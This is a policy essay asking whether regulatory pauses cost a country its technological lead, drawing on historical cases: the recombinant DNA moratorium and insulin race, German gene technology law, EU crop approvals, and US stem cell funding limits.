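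- Does slower approval weaken the companies that make a product, or does it mainly make customers wait? American drug companies have lived with demanding premarket approval since 1962, which is long enough for any lasting weakness to show.
- Did the rule cause the decline, or did it merely accompany it? Nuclear construction in the United States and digital technology in Europe are the hardest cases, because so much else was happening to both industries.
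- Is AI different? Even if deliberation did little harm to older technologies, it could be ruinous for one in which a few months' lead grows into permanent dominance. The answer depends on how quickly AI improves itself, how easily rivals can copy it, and whether the leader can stop them.

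## The recombinant DNA pause in the United States, 1974 to 1982

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. A bacterium given this DNA copies it when it divides and may make the protein that an added gene codes for. In 1974 American biologists stopped some of these experiments because nobody knew how dangerous they were. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria, the first medicine to come from the technique. This period is a good test of whether a pause changes which country leads, because a laboratory, an international scientific community and a city each paused some of the work.

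### Paul Berg's laboratory stops alone

The fears centred on *E. coli*, a bacterium that biologists use constantly and that also lives in the human gut. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people. Mertz dropped the experiment, and Berg agreed to wait. Other biologists worried that added genes might make harmless bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins.

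Nobody else had to wait, and *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Berg's group, which had led the field, lost the credit for being first to clone an animal gene. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall from Berg, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) got recombinant DNA to copy itself inside *E. coli*. By October they had done the same with frog DNA. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with them, and Berg found out only afterwards. Stanford later applied for a patent that named only Cohen and Boyer as inventors.

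This is roughly what opponents of a one-sided pause would predict. But safety concerns still allowed some versions of the experiment. Morrow chose frog DNA partly because it seemed unlikely to alarm anyone, and Berg's group could have done the same. The United States also lost nothing, because everyone involved worked in California.

### The Berg letter and the NIH guidelines

The 1973 experiments worried enough biologists that the National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a panel on the risks. On 26 July 1974 the panel published an open letter in *Science* asking researchers to put off two kinds of experiment. The first gave bacteria an antibiotic resistance that their species did not already have. The second linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into bacteria. The panel urged caution about joining other animal DNA to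 plasmids but did not ask researchers to stop doing so.

Some later accounts overstate how broad and long the pause was. *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (Stern, 1995) describes a two-year moratorium on recombinant DNA research in general. But in February 1975, seven months after the letter, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and decided, though not unanimously, that research should go ahead under strict conditions. The two years run to 23 June 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, announced detailed guidelines that were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. Until then, scientists could do some of the work but had no settled rules to plan around.

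The guidelines banned some experiments for the time being and sorted the rest by risk, as National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains. Each permitted experiment needed a level of physical containment:

- P1 meant standard laboratory practice.
- P2 added a few precautions, such as not creating aerosols.
- P3 kept the laboratory's air pressure below that of its surroundings, so that air would leak in rather than out.
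- P4 required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out, as for the most dangerous known pathogens.

The guidelines also specified how weak the bacteria had to be. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely to settle in the human bowel. EK2 strains had genetic changes that let only about one bacterium in 100 million survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers also had to confirm this weakness by feeding the bacteria to animals.

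No federal law backed these rules. NIH could withhold grants from scientists who broke them, which was a serious threat to universities but not to privately funded companies. Congress considered legislation but passed none. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, concluded in *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation* (1984) that the guidelines had helped prevent a stricter law. It also found that companies thought compliance was in their interest, and it knew of no publicised violations by them.

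NIH began to relax the guidelines in late 1978, as researchers gained experience and found no evidence of harm. By the time of OTA's assessment, more than 85% of American recombinant DNA work took place at the lowest containment levels, and many experiments were exempt.

The 1974 pause also differed from Berg's earlier one in that competitors stopped too. According to the National Library of Medicine, scientists observed it universally. Britain, France, West Germany, Switzerland and Japan later adopted guidelines like the American ones. The episode is therefore evidence about a shared pause, and provides little evidence about what would have happened if rivals had carried on.

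The Soviet Union may have been an exception. It sent three scientists to Asilomar who concealed their links to its biological weapons programme, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). The other delegates had no way to check whether such a programme was observing the pause. The Soviet Union did not become a major commercial rival, and OTA left it off its list of the five main competitors, but this would have done little to reassure anyone worried about weapons.

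Related work continued during the pause. At Harvard, Walter Gilbert and Allan Maxam found a way to read DNA sequences about ten times faster. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Har Gobind Khorana's group finished building a gene from chemicals. Khorana's project took nine years, so it wasn't a result of the pause, but these advances gave biologists better tools for when they resumed the paused experiments. Commercial activity also continued. Stanford filed its patent application in November 1974, less than four months after Cohen and Boyer signed the Berg letter. Boyer and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded Genentech in April 1976, before NIH issued its guidelines.

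### The hearings in Cambridge

Asilomar was not very democratic. The organisers let in lawyers and 16 journalists but limited the discussion to technical risks and chose not to invite a biologist who wanted to talk about the social consequences. The public had much more say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, uses city and company records to describe what happened there.

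Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, but some of its biologists objected that it would be unsafe. Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the dispute from a newspaper story in June 1976. He had often picked fights with Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard. He called public hearings and asked whether such work belonged in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. That summer the City Council imposed a three-month moratorium, which Scheffler describes as covering all recombinant DNA work in the city, and appointed a citizen board to review the hazards.

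The board's members included clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor and leaders of neighbourhood organisations. They acted as a kind of citizens' court, and wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt that the research was safe for the city. They reported that the risk of Harvard and MIT losing funds or researchers had never been an issue in their deliberations. Although the board gave no weight to falling behind, its report of January 1977 allowed most of the research to go ahead.

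The council turned the board's recommendations into an ordinance later that year. The ordinance banned P4 work, required strict compliance with the NIH guidelines, added some restrictions and health monitoring, and set up a city committee for oversight. Unlike the NIH guidelines, it bound private companies.

The ordinance did slow some researchers. David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning virologist at MIT, complained that it forbade research that NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." MIT had a P3 laboratory he could use, but Harvard's biologists had to borrow space there, at Cold Spring Harbor or further away until their own was ready. Some of that wait was ordinary building time. The city's health commissioner acknowledged that many biologists felt severely handicapped compared with colleagues elsewhere. Much of this small-scale relocation was to other American laboratories,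 so a local rule can drive a good deal of research out of a city with very little loss to the country.

### The race for human insulin

The race to make human insulin is the best test of how much harm the delays did, because several groups pursued the same goal and the NIH rules treated their methods differently. Diabetics then relied on insulin from cattle and pigs. If bacteria could make human insulin, a company could brew it in tanks.

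Gilbert's group at Harvard and another at UCSF, under William Rutter and Howard Goodman, worked with natural genes. They extracted messenger RNA, the copy of a gene that a cell reads to make a protein, and converted it back into DNA. Genentech instead paid chemists at City of Hope, a medical centre near Los Angeles, to build the gene from its chemical components.

Researchers needed a P4 laboratory to clone natural human genes, but very few existed, and most belonged to military biological research centres. Stern reports that the guidelines did not cover cloning with synthetic DNA, so Genentech needed only minimal precautions. Yi also says that the synthetic method bypassed the guidelines, and explains that they were a response to the danger of putting unknown fragments of animal or viral DNA into bacteria. Synthetic genes contained no unknown fragments because chemists built them.

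Genentech's private funding does not seem to explain the outcome, even though the guidelines formally covered only government-funded research. Gilbert's human insulin work also had private money, from Biogen, a new biotechnology company, and UCSF's had money from the drug company Eli Lilly. Both companies sent scientists abroad rather than defy the guidelines at home. Gilbert could not have used a P4 laboratory in Cambridge anyway, because the city had banned them.

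NIH's certification rule for plasmids had already set the UCSF group back by about three months. In January 1977 one of its researchers, Axel Ullrich, began cloning the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that NIH had approved but not yet certified. The group eventually destroyed those clones, and its published paper described an experiment done that April with a certified plasmid.

By the summer of 1978 Gilbert's group had bacteria that made rat insulin and was ready to try the human gene. It got a month in the P4 laboratories at Porton Down, a British military research centre. In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, he recalls flying over with essentially a laboratory in a kit. The attempt failed because the group had contaminated its starting material while preparing to travel, and noticed only after a good deal of work. Ullrich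 tried at a Lilly site in France, where the containment rules were slightly looser, but he also failed, partly because his materials became contaminated on the journey. Genentech's team, working at City of Hope, succeeded on 24 August 1978.

Yi argues that someone other than Genentech might have won if Asilomar had never happened. Arthur Riggs of City of Hope later gave some direct evidence for this, saying that the controversy over recombinant DNA had influenced a change in the plan. The rules may have helped Genentech by steering it towards synthesis and sending its competitors overseas.

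But synthesis had also become a good method in its own right. Riggs's colleague Keiichi Itakura had reduced the time needed to build a gene from years to weeks. The team had practised on somatostatin, a simpler human hormone, which its bacteria were producing by August 1977. Stern thinks that a successful trip to Porton Down might have let Harvard catch up with Genentech, but that Ullrich would have been too late even if his work in France had gone well. He attributes much of Genentech's success to its single goal, whereas university laboratories also had students to train and scientific questions to answer. Gilbert's group had spent part of 1977 on a student's approach that it later abandoned, a delay unrelated to safety.

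The rules may have set Harvard and UCSF back more than the trips abroad suggest. Without the P4 requirement, both might have started on the human gene a year or more earlier instead of working with rats. But they might have begun with rats anyway, because Harvard had a rich supply of RNA from rat tumours and researchers could answer many of the same scientific questions with the rat gene.

The rules may have shifted the win from Massachusetts to California, but they probably didn't change which country won, because all three leading groups were American. Britain had a P4 laboratory to lend and France had looser rules, but neither country produced the winner. The United States would have come closest to a national loss if Gilbert had won, because some of the profit might have gone abroad through his company, Biogen, which had its headquarters in Switzerland. Biogen had spread its laboratories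 over several countries to protect itself from any one government's decisions.

The original pause was also short compared with the roughly four years that Genentech and Lilly later needed to raise yields, build plants and win approval for their insulin. Their lead did not shut other companies out. By the start of this century, Lilly shared more than 96% of the world insulin market with Novo Nordisk of Denmark and Sanofi of France, according to *The insulin market reaches 100*. Sanofi's insulin business came from the German company Hoechst, whose own plant had waited far longer for permission.

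### Where the United States stood in 1984

Two years after the insulin approval, OTA compared the United States with its five main competitors in biotechnology. Its *Summary* (1984) found that the United States led the world in the basic science and its commercial development. Venture capital had funded more than 100 new American companies since 1976, and private investment exceeded $1 billion in 1983. In the other countries, older companies did almost all the commercial work. OTA did not think the American lead was secure, and considered Japan the most likely challenger.

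OTA's *Framework for Analysis* sorted ten influences on competitiveness roughly by importance. The top three were finance and tax incentives, government funding for research, and trained people. Health, safety and environmental regulation came in the middle group, along with intellectual property law and the links between universities and industry. The ranking was the judgement of OTA's analysts, who had few products on the market to measure. Its regulation category covered all such rules that affected biotechnology. OTA thought drug approval mattered more than the recombinant DNA guidelines and put American companies at a disadvantage.

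By then, the American guidelines were the least restrictive of the six countries' and Japan's were the most restrictive. A Japanese company needed government permission to grow more than 20 litres of recombinant bacteria, and only six companies had obtained it. OTA was describing the American rules after NIH had relaxed them. The American industry had begun under the much stricter version of 1976, so lenient rules may not explain its lead. Japan was the leading challenger despite having the strictest rules, which suggests that neither lenient nor strict guidelines were decisive.

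The speed of revision may have mattered more than the initial strictness of the rules. NIH had included a procedure for amending its guidelines and used it to loosen them within a few years. Some competing countries that had copied the guidelines were slower to relax them. Switzerland, for example, was still using an earlier, stricter American version.

This evidence does not show how large the American lead would have been without the pause. The United States led in 1973 and still led in 1984, so any loss was too small to end its lead. A smaller loss could have gone unnoticed, because every major competitor had adopted similar rules and no unrestricted country was available for comparison.

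### Did the ordinance keep companies in Cambridge?

Greater Boston now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world, and some scholars believe Cambridge's rules helped. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, call the ordinance the most restrictive in the United States and argue that it unexpectedly created a business-friendly environment that anchored the industry. Scheffler agrees, and uses the records of two early companies to show how this might have worked.

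When Biogen was looking for an American site in 1980, one of its investors warned that Cambridge's committee would limit what it could do there. Biogen chose Cambridge anyway, and a senior executive explained that the battle there was already over, while the surrounding towns remained uncertain. It then emerged that the city had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978. Biogen helped write a new one, which the council passed eight to one in April 1981. The company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but objected to an annual permit review because it was about to spend millions of dollars on the site.

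The Genetics Institute, a company founded by the Harvard biochemist Mark Ptashne, first tried to open a laboratory in cities that had no rules on recombinant DNA research. In early 1981 about 200 residents of Somerville, which neighbours Cambridge, came to a meeting about the proposed laboratory, and the city seemed ready to consider banning the research. The company gave up on the site and turned to Boston, where hundreds attended hearings and the city wrote an ordinance much like Cambridge's. The company opened a laboratory in Boston, but the site had no room to add manufacturing, and in 1982 the company moved to Cambridge.

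Certainty was especially valuable to lenders. A biotechnology laboratory could cost four times as much as ordinary office space and was hard to convert to other uses, so a bank could lose heavily if neighbours later had the laboratory shut down. Banks and landlords asked the Cambridge committee for documents showing that it had approved a company.

One confounder is that Cambridge also had Harvard and MIT. Biogen's scientific advisers wrote that being near one of these universities was "of key importance" to the laboratory's performance, and that this practically required locating in Cambridge. In MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), Scheffler also acknowledges that local talent was a draw.

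The Genetics Institute's search helps separate the two explanations, because its sites in Somerville and Boston were also close to Harvard or its medical school. Access to the university was roughly equal, but the company had an easier time where the rules were settled. Because Somerville and Boston were in the middle of a fight, this shows only that settled rules were better than a dispute. A town with neither rules nor protesters might have been better still.

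California had towns where biotechnology companies expected less pressure for regulation. Genentech's general counsel recalled that the company chose industrial South San Francisco because it feared public demands for regulation elsewhere, and that protesters had been marching in Berkeley. Cetus, based in Berkeley, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville. When Emeryville passed its own rules, Cetus stayed, hoping nobody would enforce them. In 1982 the *New York Times* attributed the industry's rapid early growth in California to rules less stringent than those in Massachusetts towns.

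Companies in California avoided local rules while companies around Boston accepted them, and both regions became centres of the industry. Both had leading research universities, which explain where the industry settled better than strict or lenient rules do. Two companies are also a small sample, and a company that ruled out Cambridge at the start would not appear in the city's files. In a 1990 survey of the Massachusetts industry, two-thirds of companies still worried that local regulations would be an obstacle.

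There is therefore only fairly weak evidence that the ordinance drew companies to Cambridge, but strong evidence that it did not drive the industry away. Ninety communities around Boston had passed recombinant DNA rules by 2024, and the industry's trade association had promoted a model ordinance based on Cambridge's. The ordinance also solved a problem that public debate had helped to create. At the Somerville meeting, an alderman asked the company's scientists how residents should feel about work that had frightened scientists five years earlier. Asilomar and the Cambridge hearings had taught the neighbours to worry, which made settled rules more valuable to Biogen and the Genetics Institute.

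## Genetic engineering in Germany and Europe: did companies leave?

In the early 1980s, German companies and researchers applied for more biotechnology patents per head than Americans did. By the early 1990s, several of Germany's largest chemical and drug companies had put their new biotechnology laboratories and factories abroad, and blamed hostile politics at home. Germany is therefore a better place to look for a national loss than the United States, where scientists and companies mostly moved from one town to another after the Cambridge ordinance.

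In *From Streets to Suites*, Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009) reconstructed what happened inside six German drug companies between 1980 and 1990, using company documents, 295 newspaper articles and interviews with 18 people who had taken part. The longest fight they describe was over a factory in Frankfurt.

### Hoechst's insulin plant

The chemical company Hoechst had made insulin in Frankfurt since 1923, and in the 1980s it wanted to make human insulin there with engineered bacteria. After the Green Party joined the state government of Hesse in 1985, Joschka Fischer's environment ministry revoked and blocked the plant's permits. A later state government restored them, but local opponents kept fighting the project. The Scientist's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire in Germany* describes how officials approved one stage and then ordered a delay after several hundred citizens protested and an environmental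 group submitted a 20-page document. The nearly complete factory stood idle from 1987.

West Germany had safety guidelines for research but no statute on factories that used engineered organisms. In *Splicing genes, splitting society*, Gill (1995) recounts that the research ministry planned to make the guidelines legally binding. Leading scientific organisations lobbied against the bill, critics called it bureaucratic, and it had failed by 1981. A law based on research guidelines might not have covered Hoechst's factory, but Parliament could probably have extended an existing law faster than it wrote a new one during a dispute.

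In November 1989 a group of citizens won a lawsuit against Hoechst in Hesse's highest administrative court. The Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked* reports that the court ordered Hoechst to immediately stop building its gene technology plant. The court held that nobody could build or run such a plant until Parliament specifically allowed the use of gene technology, reversing the usual assumption that a company may do whatever no law forbids. The ruling applied only in Hesse, but new investment in production plants then stopped throughout Germany, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Biotechnology in a Global Economy* (1991).

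By the time of the ruling, a parliamentary commission had spent two years studying genetic engineering and had strongly supported its use for medicines. The federal government had already sent a draft law to the upper house three months before the ruling. The resulting Gene Technology Act, dated 20 June 1990 (Hasskarl, 1994), sorted work into four safety levels. Laboratories doing the safest research only had to notify the authorities, while every commercial plant needed formal approval. In the second half of 1990, officials gave five companies permission to run production plants.

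Hoechst waited much longer. The Pharma Letter's *Hoechst Go-Ahead for Gentech Plant* (1994) reports that the company won approval that June to build and operate a $66.8 million insulin plant, more than two years after applying. About nine years had passed since Fischer's ministry blocked the first permits. Germany had no gene technology law for roughly five of those years. Hoechst submitted the new application a year or two after the Act, and officials spent the rest of the time considering it.

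Hoechst could begin full production only after it had built the plant. American regulators had approved Lilly's bacterial insulin in 1982, so Hoechst was at least twelve years behind. One drug executive told Weber and colleagues that launching a product a year late cut its total return by 30%, while going 50% over the development budget cut it by only 10%.

Germany's insulin manufacturing nevertheless suffered a long setback rather than a permanent departure, and Frankfurt remained a centre of production. Hoechst's successor, Aventis, got approval for another insulin plant there in December 2000 and had it ready to start operating in February 2002, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. The site now belongs to the French company Sanofi. About 4,000 people there work directly or indirectly on insulin, and CHEManager's *Sanofi investiert in hochmoderne Insulinproduktionsanlage in Frankfurt*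 (2024) reports that Sanofi is investing another €1.3 billion.

### What BASF, Bayer and Hoechst moved

In 1988 Hoechst's executive board decided to make its future biotechnology investments outside Germany, to avoid costly approval delays and bad publicity. The company began with France and Belgium, where it already had a subsidiary. But even Hoechst did not take everything abroad. It concentrated its biotechnology research in its American subsidiary and in Behringwerke, a subsidiary in Germany.

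Bayer set up biotechnology production in Berkeley, California, in the same year, while its Wuppertal plant for a haemophilia medicine was delayed. BASF chose Worcester, Massachusetts, for what was to be its main biotechnology research centre. In *New Biotech Lab To Give BASF U.S. Presence*, Bain described these moves as part of an "exodus" that also included Bayer laboratories in Connecticut and a California site for Henkel, another German chemical company. But she also wrote that BASF was looking for new markets.

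BASF's choice is the easiest to examine because Peter Moesta, who ran the venture, explained it at a conference at MIT. Leff, in the trade publication BioWorld, quotes him as saying that "the nasty situation" over public perception had pushed the company out of Germany. BASF first considered Strasbourg, just across the French border, and then the Netherlands and Japan, which suggests that it wanted to leave Germany before it knew where to go. When it later compared regions of the eastern United States, it ranked the regulatory environment first among six criteria and the scientific environment second.

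Moesta also blamed the 1990 Act, which he said severely restricted research. But BASF had settled on the eastern United States in the autumn of 1988 and signed the contract for its site in February 1989, before the Act and even before the Hoechst ruling. He spoke while German parties were discussing whether to relax the Act, so a German company had an incentive to complain about it.

American science and markets would have attracted these companies anyway. Hoechst was already collaborating with Massachusetts General Hospital in the early days of the industry. BASF had factories but no research in the United States, and its planners thought a laboratory would be a useful addition. Companies from other countries were also buying American firms. The Office of Technology Assessment lists a Japanese company's purchase of Gen-Probe in 1989 and the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche's plan in 1990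 to buy a majority of Genentech. These purchases are an imperfect comparison because Japan and Switzerland had their own rules, and some Japanese communities had protested against new research facilities.

German politics probably caused part of the relocation and affected its timing. Hoechst's board ruled out new biotechnology investments at home and BASF looked at Strasbourg first, and the appeal of American science doesn't explain either decision. It does explain why a company would want a laboratory in Massachusetts, and the United States would have won some of the investment regardless of German politics.

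The moves were also small compared with the companies. BASF at first expected to employ 230 people in Worcester, while it employed 50,000 in Germany. But research laboratories matter out of proportion to their headcount, and these did not come back. When Germany relaxed its law in the early 1990s, Bayer's chief executive called it "illusory" to expect the company to bring its biotechnology research home. This is the clearest evidence so far of relocation that lasted after a rule was relaxed.

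Moving did not make the companies successful, either. Bayer split research, development, production and marketing among several American units that had little experience working together. Bayer, Hoechst and BASF launched fewer biotechnology medicines in the 1990s than Boehringer Mannheim, Boehringer Ingelheim and Schering, three smaller companies that had kept more of their work in Germany or entered later. In Kellogg Insight's *The Fall of German Biotech* (2011), Weber says the companies that moved "didn't foresee or anticipate all the consequences".

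### A missing law or a burdensome one?

Hoechst, Bayer and BASF all made their main decisions to go abroad in 1988, when Germany had no gene technology law, so the burden of complying with the Act can't have caused them. The companies may still have feared the law Parliament would pass. Industry welcomed the Act because it ended the uncertainty.

But the missing law did not stop every company. Boehringer Mannheim got permission to expand its plant in Penzberg, Bavaria, in a few months, while BASF and the drug company Grünenthal waited a year or two for plants elsewhere. Hoechst, in Frankfurt, waited four years or more. All of them faced the same gap in national law, but it did the most harm where opponents were strong enough to use it. Bavaria had a stable conservative government and few activists. Frankfurt had experienced protesters, and control of its state, Hesse, changed hands between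 parties that disagreed about the technology.

Weber and colleagues also point to internal differences between the companies. Bayer, Hoechst and BASF also sold chemicals, and many of their executives had no stake in biotechnology. When protests made a biotechnology plant look risky, these executives could put the money into something safer, as Hoechst did with a very large acquisition in ceramics. Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim concentrated on medicines and saw biotechnology as unavoidable. But these two were also the companies in quiet, conservative regions, and with only six companies to compare, nobody can say how much of their success came from their location and how much from their focus.

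Schering's experience suggests that location did matter. In 1995, five years after the Act, it wanted to start making a multiple sclerosis medicine. It avoided building a plant in its home city of Berlin, partly because the state government there kept changing, and paid Boehringer Ingelheim to make the medicine in Baden-Württemberg. The national statute had not removed local political risk, but Schering's production stayed in Germany.

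The Act did burden companies and scientists. Companies were liable for up to 160 million marks in damage from engineered organisms, even if they had followed every rule. Scientists complained that state officials added safety measures just to obstruct them. After a campaign by industry and scientists, Parliament amended the Act in 1993 and made approval easier for small laboratories.

Gill thinks "over-regulation" is a superficial explanation for Germany's slow start. He points out that many German chemists and plant breeders saw little need for genetic engineering, and that strict enforcement resulted largely from close public scrutiny. His figures also fit poorly with the idea that the Act crushed research. Scientific laboratories using genetic engineering increased from 704 in 1987 to 1,254 in 1990 and 1,929 in 1993. The number of commercial laboratories working at larger scale barely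 changed, from 60 to 53 to 58 in the same years. The figures are rough because state governments defined these categories differently, but they suggest that the trouble was turning research into products.

### Did German biotechnology recover?

In the 1980s Germany had almost none of the start-ups that drove the American industry because it had almost no venture capital, a weakness unrelated to the insulin dispute. A German biotechnology sector emerged in the mid-1990s, as Lange (2009) notes, and many of its companies later took on the risk of developing new medicines. Its growth followed the easing of the Act in 1993, a federal programme called BioRegio, new public venture capital and a worldwide boom in technology shares. These came so close together that nobody can separate their effects.

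The number of new companies peaked in 1997 and 1998, and by 2002 it had fallen back to the level of the late 1980s and early 1990s. Parliament had not reversed the 1993 reforms, so the drop was due more to money than to the law.

In 2001 the United States had about three and a half times Germany's population, about four times as many biotechnology companies, 13 times as many employees in them and 30 times the revenue. Per head, Germany had nearly caught up in the number of companies, but the American industry still had almost four times as many employees and nearly nine times the revenue. In a collection from AICGS (2011), an American institute for German studies, Arthur Daemmrich attributes the American lead to being the "first mover" and expects it to last for many years.

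Germany therefore recovered, but only partly. The remaining gap fits the idea that countries don't regain a lost lead, but Germany's lead had been in patents, and it had never led in start-ups. Without the disputes of the 1980s, Hoechst and Bayer might have brought several more medicines to market, but Germany would still have lacked venture capital.

### Genetically modified crops

The gap between the United States and Germany was much larger in field trials of engineered plants. The US Department of Agriculture had approved 165 permits for field tests by July 1991, while German authorities had approved two by the end of that year. The United States has far more farmland than Germany, but less than eighty times as much. The first German trial, of petunias at the Max Planck Institute in Cologne, started a year late because of public opposition. German approvals then rose to six in 1994 and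 more than 20 in 1995. The 1993 reform had abolished the public hearing for field trials, and AgrEvo, a joint venture of Hoechst and Schering, had begun applying for permits.

From late 1998 until May 2004, the European Union authorised no new genetically modified crops, although it had a law for approving them. In June 1999 several governments, including those of France and Italy, declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had operated a moratorium in practice between June 1999 and August 2003 and had caused "undue delay". The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe.

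Applicants in this period knew which law applied and what they had to do under it, but governments would not make the decisions it required. For example, Hofmann (2005) reports in *Seven years lost for genetic engineering* that the American company Monsanto sued in Germany to force a decision on an insect-resistant maize that the EU had approved years earlier.

BASF fought for 13 years to get EU approval for Amflora, a potato engineered for industrial starch, according to Deutsche Welle. It succeeded in 2010, but in January 2012 it gave up on Amflora and its other products meant only for European fields, and announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant science business from Limburgerhof in Germany to Raleigh, North Carolina. Chemistry World's *German chemical giant moves its transgenic plant operations from Europe* reports a loss of 140 European jobs.

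BASF did relocate, but only partly. BASF (2012) said it would keep research in Ghent and Berlin as well as Raleigh. By then the company had also been expanding in North Carolina for over a decade. Farm Progress (2000) reported its plans for a research centre there with 150 scientists and technicians.

BASF's stated reason was a lack of customers. TechNewsLit quotes Stefan Marcinowski, a senior BASF executive, as saying that most European consumers, farmers and politicians did not accept the technology. By one estimate, about 80% of Germans in 2009 opposed altering crops to increase yields or resist pests. Faster approval would have let BASF sell Amflora sooner but would not have created demand for it. Regulation may also have shaped opinion, since years of official disagreement could make a product look dangerous. But Gill describes similar suspicion in Germany before the EU halt, and food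 producers already feared boycotts then.

A country can also have a leading company in genetically modified crops while largely keeping those crops out of its own fields. In 2018 the German company Bayer bought Monsanto, the world's best-known maker of genetically modified seeds. Europe still missed much of the farming and some of the research.

### The EU's new rules on gene-edited plants

Newer methods such as CRISPR, which Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described in 2012, let breeders make small changes at chosen places in a plant's DNA. For several years nobody was sure whether the EU's law on genetically modified organisms covered plants bred this way. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that it did, so breeders faced the same approval process that had taken BASF 13 years.

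The EU has since changed the law. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, describe Regulation 2026/1388, which the EU adopted on 17 June 2026. It divides plants made with new genomic techniques into two categories:

- Category 1 covers plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once the authorities have verified this, they treat the plant like any conventional one. Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot qualify.
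- Category 2 covers more extensive changes. These plants still need a risk assessment and authorisation under the existing rules for genetically modified organisms.

The regulation applies two years after it enters into force, so breeders cannot use the easier route before mid-2028, about sixteen years after the CRISPR discovery. ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) says the decision ended more than eight years of negotiation. Meanwhile, companies outside the EU have products such as low-gluten wheat and disease-resistant potatoes on the market or in advanced development, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*.

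Opponents say the Parliament failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders (EUbusiness, *New GMOs*, 2026). Regnault-Roger and colleagues list unresolved concerns about patents and organic farming, and note that the EU still has no comparable route for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms. If European breeders catch up after 2028, that will suggest the old approval process was holding them back. But faster approval will make little difference if shoppers reject gene-edited food as they rejected earlier modified crops.

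## US limits on stem cell funding: did the research move abroad?

Hoechst and BASF moved biotechnology abroad partly because they struggled to get permits in Germany. American stem cell scientists faced a milder obstacle from 2001. Their work stayed legal, but the federal government refused to pay for some of it. Many people still expected the research to move abroad. In 2004 more than two hundred members of the House of Representatives told President George W. Bush that leadership in the field had "shifted to the United Kingdom".

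### The policy of 9 August 2001

Embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old. They can keep dividing in the laboratory and can turn into any type of cell in the body, an ability biologists call pluripotency. Researchers hoped to use them to grow nerve cells for people with Parkinson's disease, or insulin-producing cells for diabetics. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, using embryos left over from fertility treatment. Isolating the cells destroyed the embryos, and many Americans considered this the killing of a human being.

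Since 1995 Congress had barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos, so Thomson relied on money from the biotechnology company Geron. In 2000 NIH decided it could fund research on the cells if someone else had paid to obtain them. It invited proposals, but the Bush administration put them on hold in 2001 while it reviewed the policy.

On 9 August 2001 Bush announced that federal money could support research on cell lines that already existed, but not the creation or study of new ones. A cell line is a population of cells, descended from one embryo, that laboratories can grow and share. The policy did not restrict private or state money. Congress twice voted to loosen it, and Bush vetoed both bills. President Barack Obama lifted the restriction on 9 March 2009.

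The policy allowed some federal funding, although opponents often called it a ban. The New Atlantis' *The Stem Cell Debates*, which largely defends Bush, points out that NIH spent $294 million on human embryonic stem cell research under the policy. Scientists with private money could also continue their work, but most university scientists could not easily do without federal money, which paid for 63% of American academic research according to Levine's *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries in Research* (2008).

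Bush had said that more than 60 eligible cell lines existed, but only about 21 became available to researchers. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the early lines, which made them less suitable for treating patients. Scientists who also wanted to study newer, ineligible lines had to set up a separate laboratory so that no federal money supported that work.

### A large shortfall that shrank

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) provides the most careful estimate of the damage. It starts with 16 papers on human embryonic stem cells that NIH had listed as important in June 2001. Anyone building on this research would almost certainly cite at least one of them, so the number of new papers from each country citing them each year indicates how fast that country was advancing the field.

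The study compared stem cell research with research on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists pioneered both in 1998, and biologists considered them about equally important, but RNA interference was not controversial. The techniques were different enough that scientists could not easily switch from one to the other.

The study uses difference-in-differences with an extra comparison between countries. Suppose American and foreign papers on RNA interference both doubled, and so did foreign papers on embryonic stem cells. If American papers on embryonic stem cells rose by only 20%, they would be 40% below the expected doubling (1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6).

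Furman and colleagues found that American output was 35 to 40% below the expected level overall, but most of the loss came early. The shortfall was 51% in 2001, 59% in 2002 and 2003, and 29% from 2004 to 2007. In 2007, the last year of their data, they no longer found a statistically significant gap. Estimates for single years are imprecise, so a smaller gap may have remained.

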